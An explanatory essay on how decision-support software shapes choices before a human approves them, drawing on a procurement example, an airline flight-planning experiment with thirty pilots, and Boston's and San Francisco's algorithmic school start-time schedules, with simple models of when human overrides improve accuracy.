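# Human override and visibility into alternatives in algorithmic decision support

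## How a decision can be shaped before the manager sees it

A decision support system is software that gives a person predictions, rankings or recommendations and leaves the final decision to them. Firms use such systems to choose suppliers, shortlist job applicants and set prices. Public bodies use them to plan school timetables, screen reports of child neglect and advise judges on bail. Usually the organisation names someone who approves the result and may depart from it. Departing from the recommendation is called an override, and having a person supervise the system more generally is called human oversight. How much that person decides depends on what they can see and do when they approve the result, and the system's designers fix much of that in advance.

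In an invented but ordinary case, a procurement manager at a manufacturer needs a supplier of pump housings. The purchasing software ranks three firms, shows a score and a short paragraph for each, and has already ticked the first. The company's database holds forty firms that could make the part. Five choices led from those forty firms to the one ticked.

One influence on the decision is which data the software has. It scores suppliers on price quotes and two years of delivery records because the database holds those in a usable form. The database doesn't include the news a plant engineer heard last week that one of the foundries plans to close. Relevant facts that the manager has and the system lacks are called private information, and they are among the better reasons for a manager to disagree.

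A filter then removes every firm with less than two years of delivery history, which leaves twelve. One of the removed firms is a new local foundry with a low price, and nothing on the manager's screen shows that it was ever a candidate.

The ranking depends on weights that somebody chose, perhaps at the vendor and perhaps years ago. Suppose firm K scores 90 for price and 70 for reliability, while firm M scores 70 and 88. If price counts for 60% and reliability for 40%, K leads by 82 to 77.2. If the weights are swapped, M leads by 80.8 to 78. The screen shows the manager that K ranks first, but not that different weights would put M first.

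Next, a language model condenses each file into three sentences. K's summary includes its on-time rate but omits that all its late deliveries fell in winter, when the manager's plant is busiest. Finally, the system selects K by default, so the manager can approve K with one click but must give a written reason to choose M.

Each of these steps may be reasonable, since someone has to cut forty firms down to a number that a busy manager can review. But a manager who sees only the resulting list can't tell whether the filters just saved time or also removed the best supplier.

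### Formal authority and real control

The manager in this example holds formal authority, the right to decide. Real control also requires the ability to recognise a bad recommendation, find a better action and carry it out without undue difficulty. In the World Economic Forum article *The autonomy paradox* (2026), Tony Bader, chief operating officer of Innovative Solutions, describes this gap using the examples of a recruiter with a shortlist, a credit officer with a risk score and a procurement director with a ranked list of suppliers. Each signs the decision, but the signature shows only who was accountable, not who shaped the choice. The article is an executive's argument and doesn't measure how often people approve decisions without real control. The mechanism it describes is much older than AI, and economists have analysed it in some detail.

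Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled a superior who can overrule a subordinate's proposal but must spend effort to learn whether the proposal is any good. The superior becomes informed with probability E and then picks the best project, worth B. Otherwise the superior accepts whatever the subordinate suggests. The subordinate has a suggestion with probability e, and it is worth on average a fraction α of B to the superior. The superior's expected payoff is therefore

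E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of the effort.

If the subordinate always has a proposal (e = 1), α is 0.8, and the superior has time to study one case in ten, the expected payoff is 0.82B before the cost of effort. Studying every case would add only 0.18B, so deference can be sensible. In the model, an uninformed superior also has good reason not to choose a project alone, since at least one of the untried projects is bad enough to make a blind choice worse than doing nothing. The superior therefore approves the proposal without studying it, and the subordinate has real authority without formal authority. Overload and urgency both make this more likely.

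Software has no career or perks of its own, unlike the people Aghion and Tirole wrote about, but its recommendations can still diverge from what the organisation wants. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies their argument to language models: a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even where managers keep the final sign-off. Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, tested one possible source of divergence, the training a vendor uses to steer a model towards chosen values. He had a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, rank five groups by priority in eight business decisions, before and after that training. Before it, the model put shareholders first in 69% of its rankings and customers first in 8%. Afterwards, the figures were 28% and 42%. A company that adopts the trained version also adopts those priorities, probably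 without knowing it.

Asking the system to reconsider may not help much either. Park wrote twenty business dilemmas, each with a cautious and a less cautious option, and added pressure such as looming bankruptcy. Pressure reversed the untrained Llama's choice in 67% of the tested combinations where it had first chosen the cautious option. The figure was 8.8% for the trained Llama, 25% for GPT-5 mini and 1.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Much of this resistance to pressure is welcome. One cautious option, for example, was to halt food production while contamination was rising. These were also small models answering short scripted prompts. Still, a manager who wants to see a real alternative may have to get it from a source other than the model that made the recommendation.

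### What each safeguard is for

Four things can narrow the gap between the right to decide and real control, and each guards against a different failure.

Alternatives are the other actions the manager could take, including those the system ranked lower, filtered out or never generated. Without seeing them, a manager may recognize that firm K is a poor choice but not know what to choose instead. An explanation is information about why the system produced its output, such as the inputs it used, their weights or its reasons. It is meant to help the manager tell a good recommendation from a bad one, rather than accept or reject recommendations blindly.

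A manager who knows better than the system needs both the right and the practical ability to override it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call powers that only seem to make a difference "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. A power that does work can be nearly as useless if using it is too burdensome. Albabtain (2026), in *Strategic Adoption of AI-Enabled Decision-Making Systems*, a doctoral research plan with no results yet, expects managers to follow recommendations they doubt when an override requires extensive paperwork or exposes them to scrutiny. Performance targets that reward agreement with the system would also discourage overrides.

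An audit trail is a record that lets others reconstruct what the system showed, what the person did and why. Without one, there may be no way to tell later whether the manager exercised judgement or merely clicked, or whether past overrides did any good. Bader calls for recording what the system ranked, filtered, summarised or set as the default, along with the approver's name. In the pump-housing case, this record would include the twenty-eight firms that the filter removed.

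Researchers with different starting points reach similar requirements. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring (noticing that something is wrong) and intervention (having the opportunity, skill and resources to stop or change it). *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), on AI in research teams, counts human approval as substantive only if the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate. EU, UK and Californian law also try to define when a human is really involved in a decision. Sterz and colleagues require causal power and knowledge of the situation, along with two conditions that no display can supply. The person must have self-control, which includes the capacity to stay attentive through dull work, and must want to reduce the risk. A manager with two hundred approvals to clear before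 lunch may also not have time to use the safeguards on the screen.

### From all the options to one

Engineers have long considered how many options a system should show. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of the remote control of underwater vehicles, sets out ten levels of automation. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. Levels 2 to 5 matter most for a manager with a recommendation on the screen.

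| Level | What the computer does | In the pump-housing case |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | All forty firms |
| 3 | Narrows the selection to a few | Three firms |
| 4 | Suggests one | Firm K |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the human approves | Firm K, with the order ready to send |

At level 3 the manager no longer sees most of the options, and at level 4 can no longer compare them. A recommendation-only interface, which presents one answer without the rejected options or the evidence for it, sits at level 4 or 5. Experimenters have since compared designs of this kind directly, for instance in airline flight planning. Offering a few options remains common. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) placed 36 systems for exploring data on the scale and found that 20 of them do this instead of offering the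 full set.

In a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan recalls that the scale was a reply to the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and that it was never meant to guide design. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, calls the scale "mind-limiting" because, on its single dimension, more automation must mean less human control. Shneiderman argues that designers can aim for high levels of both automation and control. For example, purchasing software could search all forty firms automatically and still let the manager adjust the weights and see how the ranking changes.

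In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed a refinement that fits the supplier case better. It separates four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The pump-housing software leaves the choice with the manager, as level 3 would suggest, but it has almost wholly automated the acquisition and analysis of information, which a single number for the level of automation doesn't show.

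### Two ways to be wrong about a recommendation

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) use "over-reliance" to mean following a wrong recommendation and "under-reliance" to mean rejecting a correct one. They hold that people rely on a system appropriately when they can tell its correct advice from its incorrect advice and act on the difference. They warn against inferring appropriate reliance from agreement alone, since a person who accepts everything from an accurate system will often be right without having judged any of its advice. Of the 22 experiments they reviewed, 20 used novices, so what researchers know about reliance comes mostly from people with no expertise in the task.

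Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated output and search less for evidence against it. Sterz and colleagues quote a definition in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias is one of several causes of over-reliance. For example, a manager who checks firm K carefully, but approves it because the file omits the winter delays, has over-relied without showing this bias.

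Organisations tend to have one figure to hand, the override rate, which is the share of recommendations that people depart from. It mixes good departures with bad ones. A simple model, the author's own illustration with invented numbers, separates them. Let the system be right with probability p. The manager rejects wrong recommendations at rate h and right ones at rate f. After rejecting a wrong recommendation, the manager finds the right alternative with probability r. If rejecting a right recommendation always leads to a wrong decision, the accuracy of manager and system together is

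p·(1 − f) + (1 − p)·h·r.

The system alone has accuracy p, so overriding raises accuracy only if (1 − p)·h·r is greater than p·f, that is, if the manager corrects more errors than they introduce.

If p is 0.9, then across 1,000 decisions, 900 recommendations are right and 100 are wrong. Manager A has h = 0.5 and f = 0.02. Manager B has h = 0.05 and f = 0.07.

| Per 1,000 decisions | A, r = 1 | B, r = 1 | A, r = 0.3 |
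|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 18 | 63 | 18 |
| Total overrides | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Correct final decisions | 932 | 842 | 897 |

Managers A and B both override 6.8% of the time, but A raises accuracy from 90% to 93.2%, while B lowers it to 84.2%. The override rate alone doesn't reveal this difference. More generally, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that when a system is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time, joint accuracy can range from 33.3% to 100%. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schöffer et al., 2025) also argues for distinguishing reliance from decision quality.

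The last column matters most for the design of the screen. Manager A spots bad recommendations as well as before but, without the rest of the list, now finds the right alternative only three times in ten. Accuracy falls to 89.7%, slightly below that of the system alone. A breaks even with the system at r = 0.36. Below that, the company would get higher accuracy by not letting A refuse recommendations.

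Psychologists have a standard measure of the difference between A and B, called sensitivity, or d′. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats the checking of AI work as a problem of signal detection and calculates a checker's sensitivity as d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA). H is the share of errors the checker corrects, FA is the share of true statements the checker wrongly changes, and Φ⁻¹ converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. With h as H and f as FA, d′ is about 2.05 for A and about −0.17 for B, a little worse than rejecting recommendations at random. A test that counts only the errors people catch would give full marks to someone who rejects everything.

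These results call for some caution because the model treats every mistake as equally serious, which is seldom true in purchasing. A bad supplier may stop a production line, while a needless switch from K to M may add a little to the price. Even at r = 0.3, A's overrides do more good than harm once fixing an error is worth more than 1.2 times the loss from spoiling a right answer. The results also depend on how accurate the system is. At p = 0.99, manager A would lower accuracy to 97.5% even with perfect knowledge of the alternatives, because so few errors remain to catch. As systems improve, people need to override them more selectively to add anything.

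Experiments can measure the terms of the model directly. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people ten logic questions from the American law school admission test, with AI answers that were right on six and wrong on four. Those who saw only the AI's answer agreed with it on 62.5% of the questions it got right, which makes f 0.375. On the questions it got wrong, they found the correct answer 27.5% of the time, which is h·r. The formula gives 0.6 × 0.625 + 0.4 × 0.275, or 48.5%, which matches the observed accuracy. The AI alone would have scored 60%. A group that also read an explanation written by a language model scored 72.5%, accepting 89.2% of the AI's right answers and correcting 47.5% of its wrong ones. Each group had only twenty people, and other kinds of explanation improved accuracy much less.

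Even in the best group, people corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors, although the test was multiple choice and they could see every alternative, an advantage that a procurement manager lacks. The researchers could calculate these rates because they knew the right answers, but a company that buys its pump housings from K does not find out how M would have performed.

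## Airline flight planning: a recommended route against routes the pilot draws

An airliner seldom flies exactly the route in its flight plan. Storms grow, traffic builds up or a runway closes, and the crew works out a new route with air traffic control and the airline's dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. Each of the many possible routes trades fuel and time against safety and comfort, and a computer can search them far faster than a pilot can. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied how such computer searches affect the pilot's judgement. Thirty airline pilots rerouted flights around storms, ten on each of three versions of the same software.

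### Three versions of one tool

The software ran on a Macintosh with two screens. One showed a map of the United States with the aircraft, its planned route and whatever weather the pilot chose to display, current or forecast for an hour ahead. The other listed each leg of a route with its altitude and expected turbulence, and compared up to four routes by arrival time, flying time, distance and remaining fuel.

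In the first version, the pilot sketched a route by clicking on a series of navigation points, and the computer worked out altitudes, fuel and times. The second version added a search function that found the shortest route within the pilot's limits on turbulence and precipitation. The third version had both functions and also showed a suggested route on the map as soon as the case opened. The computer found this route using the strictest limits, no turbulence and no precipitation. The researchers told pilots in this group that they could accept the suggestion, keep the original route or "develop your own".

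All three versions gave pilots access to the same data. Even the third therefore offered much more than a recommendation-only interface, since the pilot could draw any other route and see its costs within moments. Pilots also did not have to justify rejecting a recommended route.

The pilots came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The researchers randomly assigned them to the versions and spent about half of a three-hour session training them. Every pilot then worked through the same four cases in the same order, thinking aloud.

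### Two cases with a good suggestion

In Case 1, a flight from Portland to the Chicago area meets a solid line of thunderstorms too tall to fly over. All thirty pilots went north of it. In each of the two groups with access to the computer's suggestions, nine of the ten pilots took its exact route. Of the ten pilots who sketched routes without suggestions, only two drew that route, and six stayed farther from the storm. Four of the sketchers worked out both northern and southern routes in detail, which none of the other twenty pilots did.

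Layton and colleagues traced the sketchers' caution to one point on the map, where they had to choose between turning towards Chicago and carrying on past the storm. Because sketchers built their routes a leg at a time, they zoomed in to make this choice, saw how close the shorter leg ran to the forecast storm and wondered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Eighteen of the twenty pilots with a route from the computer looked at it only on the national map, where it seemed fine. The researchers had predicted in general terms that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertainty, but they hadn't foreseen this effect in Case 1.

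This did no harm here, because every route the pilots chose was reasonable. The computer's route also required less fuel than some of the others. Two pilots who sketched their own routes left the original route later than they should have, a mistake the search function would have prevented.

Case 2 favoured the computer more clearly. A line of storms blocked a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois. There were tailwinds to the north and headwinds to the south, but the southern storm looked smaller, which made a southern route attractive. Four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Nine pilots in the second group and all ten in the third went north.

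More of the sketchers explored alternatives. Eight of them worked out routes in both directions, compared with five pilots in the second group and four in the third. But three sketchers never opened the map of winds, so they missed an important difference between the routes, which was that the southern one had strong headwinds. Some pilots in the study didn't know how to read the wind charts.

### A case where the computer trusted the forecast

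Software is brittle when it works well in the situations its designers planned for and fails in others. Smith et al. (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, list four causes. Designers can't foresee every situation, and they sometimes simplify on purpose because of cost, time or the limits of the technology. They may also misjudge how their system will behave, or build it incorrectly. The usual remedy, which Case 3 tested, is to have a person make the final decision.

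The flight goes from Cheyenne, Wyoming, to San Antonio, Texas, through widely scattered thunderstorms. The researchers used real weather data and picked the case because their software, which treated the forecast as certain, handled it badly. Under the strictest limits on turbulence and precipitation, the software proposed an eastern route between two severe storm cells, extremely close to the forecast position of one of them. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, and the two cells could have grown together. If the pilot accepted light turbulence and light precipitation, the software instead proposed a western route, which the researchers considered more reasonable. Pilots in the automatic group saw the eastern route first and had to relax the limits or sketch to get a western one.

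| Pilots out of ten | Sketching only | Search on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the poor eastern route in Case 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Worked out more than one direction in Case 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The same in Case 2 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| The same in Case 3 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| The same in Case 4 | 6 | 5 | 9 |

The automatic group did worst in Case 3 even though nine of its ten pilots had looked at another direction in detail. That count probably overstates slightly how much they explored, because they began with one direction already on the screen and had to add only one more, while pilots who sketched their own routes had to draw both. Still, most of the automatic group clearly did not accept the suggestion without examining it.

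One pilot examined a better route and still rejected it. He compared the suggested eastern route with the original before opening any weather display. After looking at the weather, he sketched a western route and checked it for turbulence. The forecast showed moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet over the last third of the flight, so he dropped that route and took the eastern one. In the debriefing, he told the researchers that he would prefer the western route to the one he had selected.

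Several pilots in the automatic group reasoned in much the same way. According to Layton and colleagues, they first rejected the western route because it failed on one criterion, without weighing it as a whole against the eastern one. The psychologist Amos Tversky had named this habit elimination by aspects. Then, with no third route in mind, they accepted the suggested one. They gave no sign of having considered what would happen if the storms beside the eastern route moved or grew.

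Turbulence was also an unlucky choice of criterion. The computer had searched for a route with no forecast turbulence, so checking the turbulence forecast was bound to favour its suggestion. The eastern route was dangerous because the forecast might be wrong, and the software did not account for that possibility. The procurement manager from the earlier example would have the same problem if they compared firms M and K on price alone, because K ranked first due to the heavy weight on price.

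Layton and colleagues are wary of calling this over-reliance. They accept that the suggestion led pilots towards a bad route but think the term explains too little to guide a designer. Cases 1 and 3 support their view. In Case 1, the pilots with suggestions searched less, as the usual account of automation bias would predict. In Case 3, the automatic group searched more, yet four of its pilots still ended up with the bad recommendation. Only encouraging those pilots to look at more routes would not have addressed the problem, which was how they compared the routes they had.

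Not every pilot accepted the suggested route. One pilot in the second group searched under the strictest limits and received the same eastern route. He then sketched two western routes, studied the weather trends at length and chose one of his own routes, noting that he might have to change it on the way.

Sketching didn't guarantee a good route either. The one sketcher who chose the eastern route did so without help. He picked each next point because it was farther from the nearest storm, and never compared the eastern and western routes as a whole. He too said afterwards that west was clearly better. Another sketcher drew a route east around the entire storm system that used 24% more fuel than the western route. Two sketchers made six attempts each before settling on a route, and a crew in the air may not have time for that.

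### How much ten pilots can show

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report by Smith, McCoy and colleagues on the same thirty pilots, states that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". The difference was four pilots in ten against one in ten. A Fisher exact test, which suits small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.30, so if the design had no effect, a split at least this uneven would turn up in roughly three experiments out of ten. Pooling the two groups that could get suggestions, seven pilots in twenty against one in ten, lowers the p-value only to about 0.21. With so few pilots, the rate of four in ten is also very uncertain, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

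The fixed order of the cases may also have mattered. Before Case 3, pilots in the automatic group had seen two good suggestions, which gave them some reason to trust the third. Many workplaces are similar, since a useful system is usually right, but the order means the result can't be attributed to the design of the screen alone.

The evidence from Case 1 is much stronger. The difference in chosen routes would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p below 0.004), and the pilots' spoken reasoning fits the explanation. It seems safe to conclude that the suggestions changed what pilots thought about. It is plausible that the suggestions led more pilots to choose a dangerous route, but thirty pilots are too few to establish this.

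If the counts are taken at face value, Cases 2 and 3 also show why a good average isn't enough to justify a suggestion. Compared with sketching, the automatic suggestion kept four more pilots in ten off the slower route in Case 2 but led three more in ten to the poor route in Case 3. Suppose flying between the two storm cells is a hundred times as bad as losing eight minutes and 3% of the fuel. The suggestions then do more harm than good once about 13 flights in 1,000 resemble Case 3 and the rest resemble Case 2. If it is only ten times as bad, the threshold is about 118 in 1,000. These ratios are invented, but an airline would need to estimate how bad each outcome is and how often it occurs. Brittle failures are hard to count in advance because designers haven't foreseen them.

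### What the researchers would have built instead

Layton and colleagues wanted the computer to keep searching for routes while the pilot did more of the comparing. They call it too simplistic to avoid automation just to keep people involved, since pilots who sketched their own routes also made poor choices.

Their main proposal was to have the computer show the best route in each direction, for instance one north and one south of the storm. The pilot would then have to look at the weather to choose between them, and might ask the same question about the forecast as the sketchers had in Case 1. Another was to let the pilot set a turbulence limit and have the map dim every airway that exceeded it, leaving the remaining choices visible. The software could also warn the pilot about a route too close to a developing storm, or not suggest it at all.

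Some pilots planned the first minutes of a flight while looking at the forecast for an hour later, apparently without noticing which display they had open. The researchers therefore recommended that the screen make it obvious what time the forecast was for. They also advised against adding data just because it might be useful, and suggested combining related information, such as precipitation and turbulence at different altitudes, in one display. It might also help to have the crew review routes that the dispatcher proposed, or have the dispatcher review the crew's.

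Case 4 gave the researchers a reason to keep the sketching tool, whatever else the computer offered. On a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans, a northern route around an isolated storm saved three minutes and about 2% of the fuel, but the storm was drifting toward that route. Ten of the thirty pilots accepted the extra time and fuel to go south. Five of the ten pilots in the sketching group took the northern route, as did five in the second group and seven in the third, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers saw no objective way to say who was right, because pilots differed in how they judged the storm and in how much risk they would accept to save fuel.

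The study did not test any of these designs, and the researchers saw a weakness in their main one. A pilot who is given two or three routes may fixate on them and miss a better one that the computer left out. Later experiments used other tasks to examine whether a short list helps people catch a wrong recommendation.

### Before or after the recommendation

The same team repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) describes the two experiments as identical apart from the participants. Smith et al. (1997) consider both groups and conclude that a recommendation shown early in a person's own work on a problem can change how they assess the situation as well as how they judge the alternatives. A poor recommendation can strongly push them towards a poor decision. A list of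 alternatives may not be enough to counter this, because the person may already see the problem in the computer's terms by the time they turn to the list.

Hayes, Larson and Ravinder report in *Weasel* that the harm in the 1997 study seemed smaller when people explored the problem themselves before seeing the computer's solution. When they evaluated Weasel, a program that helps military planners work out where enemy forces might be, one of their questions was whether this held outside aviation. The flight-planning experiment with pilots can't settle whether exploring first helps, because its sketchers never received a suggestion and no other group drew routes before seeing one. Later laboratory studies have tested this directly by delaying or withholding recommendations.

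A more recent study, *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), compared recommendations with continuous support, which helps pilots throughout a decision. In the study, 32 professional pilots worked on diversions, the choice of another airport when a flight can't continue as planned. A recommendation leads the pilot to start from an answer and reason backwards, while continuous support is meant to help the pilot reason forwards from the situation. Continuous support allowed pilots to think more beyond the limits of the system, and they decided faster when they also had recommendations. But this forward reasoning could be disrupted, so continuous support doesn't ensure that people will keep thinking for themselves.

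Airline dispatchers now use similar commercial software. Alaska Airlines adopted a system called Flyways in 2021, and its head of network operations control told BTPM (2026) that it makes suggestions but doesn't decide the route. The airline credits it with saving roughly a million gallons of fuel a year. According to Aerospace America, the suggestions arrive while the dispatcher is planning a route. For example, Flyways might suggest a slight change that would find better winds and save seven minutes. The dispatcher therefore already has at least part of a plan to compare with the suggestion. During a six-month trial that began in mid-2020, dispatchers accepted 32% of the suggestions, so they weren't accepting them automatically, though some of those they rejected may have been good.

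Whether pilots see the computer's recommendation before or after forming their own view changes what they have to decide. A pilot who has already worked out a western route when the computer proposes an eastern one can compare the two. If the pilot sees the eastern route first, the question tends to become whether there is a good enough reason to leave it, and one fault in the alternative may end the search. Forming a view first takes time, and the view may be wrong, as Case 2 shows. But the pilot doesn't have to draw a complete route. They could note which directions look possible and what would make each one dangerous, then let the computer calculate the fuel.

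## School start times in Boston and San Francisco: one optimal plan against many near-optimal ones

The flight-planning researchers wanted the computer to show pilots the best route in each direction instead of recommending one. A school district that sets its start times by computer faces a similar design choice, with far more possible answers. If each of 133 schools can open at any of three times, there are 3¹³³ possible schedules, or about 3 × 10⁶³. In 2017 Boston used an optimisation algorithm to produce one schedule, announced it and dropped it within weeks. In 2021 San Francisco, working with two of the researchers who had worked on Boston's schedule, let its officials compare thousands of schedules and adopted one.

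### Boston's single plan

A school district needs fewer buses if it spreads its start times across the morning, because a bus that drops off students at 7:30 can then collect students for a school that opens an hour later. The cost of changing one school's start time therefore depends on when the others open.

In the winter of 2016, Boston Public Schools launched a competition for a better way to plan its buses. Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won it. Their software assigned students to stops, joined the stops into routes and assigned buses to the routes. According to the paper *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, the software cut the bus fleet by 7% in the summer of 2017.

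The team also built a model to choose school start times. This required estimating how the times affect bus costs and reconciling those costs with competing aims (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, *From School Buses to Start Times*, 2019). Boston wanted fewer teenagers starting before 8:00 a.m., because early starts cut into their sleep, and fewer young children leaving school after 4:00 p.m. The resulting plan would have reduced the share of high school students starting before 8:00 from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary students leaving after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. It would also have saved the district another $12 million a year.

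But the plan changed the hours of 105 of the city's 125 schools (Mission Hill Gazette, *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community*, 2018). The median change was one hour. To let high schools start later without buying more buses, the district had to start many elementary schools earlier. According to Campus Safety's *Boston Public Schools to Change Start Times in 2018*, the district left MIT to determine the "mathematically proven best case scenario".

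The School Committee approved the change unanimously in early December 2017. On 11 December, adamg reported in *Angry elementary-school parents to descend on School Committee meeting en masse* (2017) that some elementary schools would start as early as 7:15 and that a petition against the new times had more than 5,300 signatures. According to WGBH (2017), parents told the district that earlier dismissals would make them pay for more after-school care. A statement on the website of QUEST, a Boston parents' group, called the decision "not racially equitable" and likely to harm families of colour. "Your algorithm does not value our kids," one mother said at a packed committee meeting.

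On 22 December Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the plan, writing that it had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". The district kept using the bus-routing software.

Even if the model was right about everything it measured, the published plan didn't show how much of the savings a less disruptive plan would have given up. *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) mentions a spreadsheet from city councillor Michelle Wu's office that listed how far each school's hours would move. Parents could use it to see how the plan would affect them, but not whether changing 60 schools instead of 105 would reduce the savings by $1 million or $10 million.

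### Plans that cost nearly the same

Let C* be the cost of the cheapest possible plan. The near-optimal set contains every workable plan x whose cost C(x) satisfies

C(x) ≤ (1 + ε)C*,

where ε is the extra share of cost that the district will accept. If the cheapest plan costs $40 million and ε is 0.02, the set holds every plan that costs up to $40.8 million.

In *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982) argued for examining near-optimal plans because models of public planning problems leave out some important issues. These issues may be qualitative, nobody may have thought of them, or the decision-makers may not have revealed them. Many plans often score almost equally on the issues in the model but differ drastically from each other, so some may be much better on the issues it omits.

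Suppose a model minimises bus costs and finds these three schedules. The numbers are invented, and the last two columns show factors that are not in the model.

| Schedule | Bus cost | Above the cheapest | Families who need new after-school care | Elementary schools that finish at the same time as their neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40.0 million | 0% | 3,000 | 10 |
| B | $40.4 million | 1% | 1,200 | 12 |
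| C | $40.7 million | 1.75% | 2,800 | 45 |

A recommendation-only interface would show officials just schedule A. If they saw all three schedules, they would know that B spares 1,800 families the search for after-school care for an extra $400,000, or about $222 per family per year. They would also know that C lets teachers at 35 more schools meet for joint training in the afternoon, at about $20,000 per school. Officials may decide that neither is worth the money, but they can't weigh these options if they see only A.

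Schedule A also may not be the cheapest. If each cost estimate could be off by 1% in either direction, A might actually cost $40.4 million and C $40.3 million.

Finding such schedules takes some care, because a computer asked for the next-cheapest plan will often return the first one with a single school moved. Brill and his colleagues called their solution Hop, Skip, Jump. In the school case, let x(s,t) be 1 if school s opens at time t and 0 otherwise. The computer first finds the cheapest plan and puts every pairing of school and time that it uses into a list K. It then stops minimising cost and treats cost as a limit instead:

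minimise the sum of x(s,t) over all pairings in K, subject to C(x) ≤ (1 + ε)C*.

The sum counts how many pairings the new plan repeats, so minimizing it makes the new plan as different from the first as the budget allows. The computer adds the new plan's pairings to K and searches again, until it has enough plans or can't find another that differs much. If the second plan leaves only 50 of 133 schools at their old times, the planner learns that 83 schools can move for at most 2% more money.

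Two plans can differ only in ways that people don't care about. For example, eighty-three schools might all change their hours while the same neighbourhoods still get the earliest starts. In a later report, Chang, Brill and Hopkins described other ways to generate "good and different" plans, including a random method, and applied them to a wastewater treatment system.

The choice of ε also matters, because if the gentlest schedule costs $42 million, a 2% limit excludes it. Officials would then see many schedules but not the one they might have liked best. How much to pay for aims outside the model is a policy question, so officials should be able to change the limit.

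### San Francisco's spreadsheet

A 2019 California law required most middle schools to start no earlier than 8:00 and high schools no earlier than 8:30, from autumn 2022. In December 2020 San Francisco's chief of school operations asked Delarue for help. He, Martin and Zhen Lian combined a fast algorithm with tools that let officials explore the schedules themselves, an approach they call interactive optimisation in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* (Lian, Delarue and Martin, 2025).

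In Boston, the computer took about thirty minutes to produce an optimised schedule. For San Francisco, the researchers simplified the bus problem by using a much rougher estimate of transport costs, which cut the time to tens of seconds, Delarue told UVA Darden, the business school where he teaches. They now wanted schedules that were "good enough" and wouldn't greatly exceed the bus budget, rather than the best one.

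Next they generated a varied stock of a few thousand such schedules by running the algorithm under different priorities. Speed was essential because producing 3,000 schedules one after another would take about 62 days at thirty minutes each, but 25 hours at thirty seconds each. Lian and her co-authors cite the 1982 paper by Brill and his colleagues and apply the same idea to a whole school district.

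The researchers then made the schedules searchable through a Google spreadsheet. Officials ticked boxes for the constraints they cared about, and the spreadsheet returned the best schedules that met them. According to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), officials could see how their choices affected transport costs, community preferences and disruption to existing routines. They could then change their selections and compare again.

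By April 2021 SFUSD had its new schedule, with schools opening at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. It took effect that August and saves nearly $5.5 million a year in transport. The district's *School Start and End Times for 2025-26* still lists the same three times.

*Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises the project and credits the tool with "objective discovery". People who can't list everything they want from a school timetable can often compare two timetables and say which is worse, and in explaining why, they may name an aim that nobody had given the computer. San Francisco's final schedule reflects at least one aim unrelated to buses: many nearby elementary schools finish at the same time, which makes room for teacher training. An algorithm that only minimised bus costs would have produced this only by chance.

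Lian and her co-authors also give a more general argument for letting officials explore alone. Officials know what the schools need and researchers know how to compute a schedule, so each group has to wait for the other. In their mathematical model of this exchange, reducing the dependence between the two groups matters more than making either one faster. As an invented example, suppose officials need 20 rounds of revision and wait three days for the researchers each time, or 60 days in total. Cutting the computing time from 30 minutes to 30 seconds saves less than ten hours. If officials can do 15 of the rounds themselves, they save 45 days.

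### Are thousands of options too many?

Nobody can compare 3,000 timetables for 133 schools, and a manager who received them as a list would probably pick one near the top. Officials avoided this by ticking boxes in the spreadsheet for the conditions a schedule had to meet, instead of reading the schedules. If half of the schedules meet each condition and the conditions are unrelated, ticking seven boxes reduces 3,000 schedules to about 23, and the best few of those fit on one screen.

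The purchasing software in the earlier example also filtered its options, cutting forty suppliers to twelve, but the manager didn't choose that filter and couldn't see what it had removed. San Francisco's officials set their own filters and could undo any of them to see how much cheaper the best remaining schedule became.

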